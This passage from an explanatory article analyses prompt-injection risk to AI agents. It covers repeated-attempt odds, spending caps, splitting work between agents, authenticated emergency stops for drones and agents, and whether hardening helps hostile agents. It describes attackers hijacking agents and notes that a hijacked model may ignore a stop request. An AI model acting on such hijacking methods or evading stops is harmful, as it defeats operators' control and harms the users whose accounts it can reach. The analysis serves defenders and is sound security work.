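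The study's design makes the models look weaker than complete products would. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the Gemini models, and the attackers tried to make each model take a random harmless action, so the test did not measure whether a model would have refused to do something harmful, such as stealing a password. However, an attacker with more money could make more than 320 attempts. The researchers conclude that developers should not rely on training alone.

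### What a hundred attempts do

Suppose a single attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time and attempts are independent. All 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

An agent that handles email may face 100 attempts in a day, since sending a message costs the attacker almost nothing. Halving the success rate per attempt to 0.5 per cent reduces the chance of at least one success to 39 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require a success rate of about 1 in 10,000 per attempt. A drone's 64-bit command code far exceeds that standard, but none of the trained models in the table comes close except in the most limited setting.

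Repeated attacks on an agent are not independent. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 100 would have succeeded 99 per cent of the time, but the measured figure was 63 per cent. A likely reason is that some situations are much easier to exploit than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one. However, an adaptive attacker can learn from each failure, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. A calculation that assumes independence can show that repetition increases the risk, but it should not replace a test with many attempts.

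Operators can also limit the number of attempts. If an agent's software blocks a sender after ten suspicious messages, the attacker's chance of success in the 1 per cent example falls from 63 to about 10 per cent. However, an attacker can switch to new addresses, and the software can count only the attempts it detects.

### Limiting what a captured agent can do

Limiting the damage a captured agent can do often helps more than making it slightly harder to capture. Suppose an agent can make payments from an account holding $100,000, and an attacker who captures the agent takes all the money it can reach. The expected loss is the chance of capture multiplied by the amount the agent can reach.

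| Protection | Chance of capture in 100 attempts | Most the attacker can take | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% success per attempt | 63% | $100,000 | About $63,000 |
| 0.5% success per attempt | 39% | $100,000 | About $39,000 |
| 1% success per attempt, $500 limit | 63% | $500 | About $320 |

The developer would have to cut the success rate of each attempt about 300-fold to match the $500 limit through resistance alone. The limit also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising them.

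A limit on an agent's actions has to apply to their total. An agent limited to $500 per payment can still empty the account by making many payments. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* makes a similar point about actions that look routine individually but do serious harm in combination.

Some harms are hard to limit in this way. A single message can reveal a trade secret, and an agent that manages a hospital's computers needs broad access to be useful. Resistance matters much more in such cases, and so does dividing the work. One agent, with no access to anything valuable, could read outsiders' messages and pass a second agent only a few fixed fields, such as a date and an order number. An attacker who captured the first agent could send a false date but could not give the second agent new instructions.

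### The emergency stop is also a way in

An operator needs a quick way to stop a misbehaving machine, but anyone else who can send the stop command can switch it off too. A legitimate company whose delivery drones obeyed any stop command, as the Coreflood malware did, could lose its whole fleet to one forged message. Text that triggers refusals gives strangers a similar way to halt a legitimate AI agent.

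Remote stop commands need the strongest authentication in the system, because an attacker could send one from anywhere in the world and reach every machine at once. There is a good argument for making on-site stops easy to trigger, since the person who first sees the danger may not have a key, and a forged stop usually does less harm than a runaway machine. Factories therefore put large red buttons on their robots that anyone nearby can press, and an attacker would have to enter the factory to press one.

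Strong authentication does not have to slow the stop, because checking a code takes a tiny fraction of a second. The greater danger is that nobody with a key is available. An operator can give several people their own keys and let any one of them stop the machine, but require two to restart it. The stop key should also do nothing else, so that someone who steals it can ground a fleet of drones but not fly them away.

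A drone's "stop" command has to mean something like "land at the nearest safe place", since switching off the motors would make it fall. For an AI agent, software outside the model should end the program and cancel its passwords. A message asking the model to stop is just more text for it to interpret, and a hijacked model may ignore it.

An alternative is to let a machine run only while it keeps receiving authenticated permission. The operator stops it by withholding permission, so an attacker can't keep it running by blocking a stop command. However, an attacker can then stop the machine by blocking the permission. That may be acceptable for an AI agent in a data centre, where it would only interrupt a job, but much less so for a drone above a city.

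### Hardening also protects hostile agents

People with bad intentions can use the same protections. If a smuggler's drone authenticates its commands, police can't take it over by imitating the handset. A criminal whose AI agent ignores planted instructions is less likely to lose it to a counterstrike like the one in Mantis. Attackers who rent an honest developer's model, or steal access to it, can also benefit from every improvement the developer makes.

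Some attackers do not yet benefit much from model hardening. In the agent-swarm study, the downloadable models, which an attacker can run privately, were hijacked in 99 of 100 scenarios. That figure greatly overstates a defender's chances because a defender rarely gets the hundreds of attempts behind it. No published experiment appears to have measured how hardening a hostile model changes a defender's chance of taking control of it, so the effect has to be inferred from tests on honest agents.

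Building a police override key into every drone would be risky, because many police forces would need access to the key and a criminal who obtained it could commandeer every drone that accepted it. The key would let officers land a suspicious drone safely without first studying its radio format, and most careless hobbyists would never remove the feature, but serious smugglers would buy or build drones without it. The risk is greater for AI agents, because an attacker could try a leaked phrase on millions of them with almost no effort.

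The case for hardening agents is stronger, because honest agents probably far outnumber hostile ones and anyone can exploit a weakness left open for defenders. Defenders can still block a hardened agent, feed it false information or send it to an isolated copy of the real system, since none of these requires the agent to follow their instructions.

Hardening also need not make a model more willing to attack. The Opus 5.5 tests show that resisting planted instructions and refusing to do harm are separate qualities. Without its production safeguards, the model resisted injections at least as well as Opus 5 but refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic tested. A developer can strengthen both qualities. A hardened agent that recognises its attack as harmful may still stop when a defender's text points out the harm, unless the attacker has removed its safety training.
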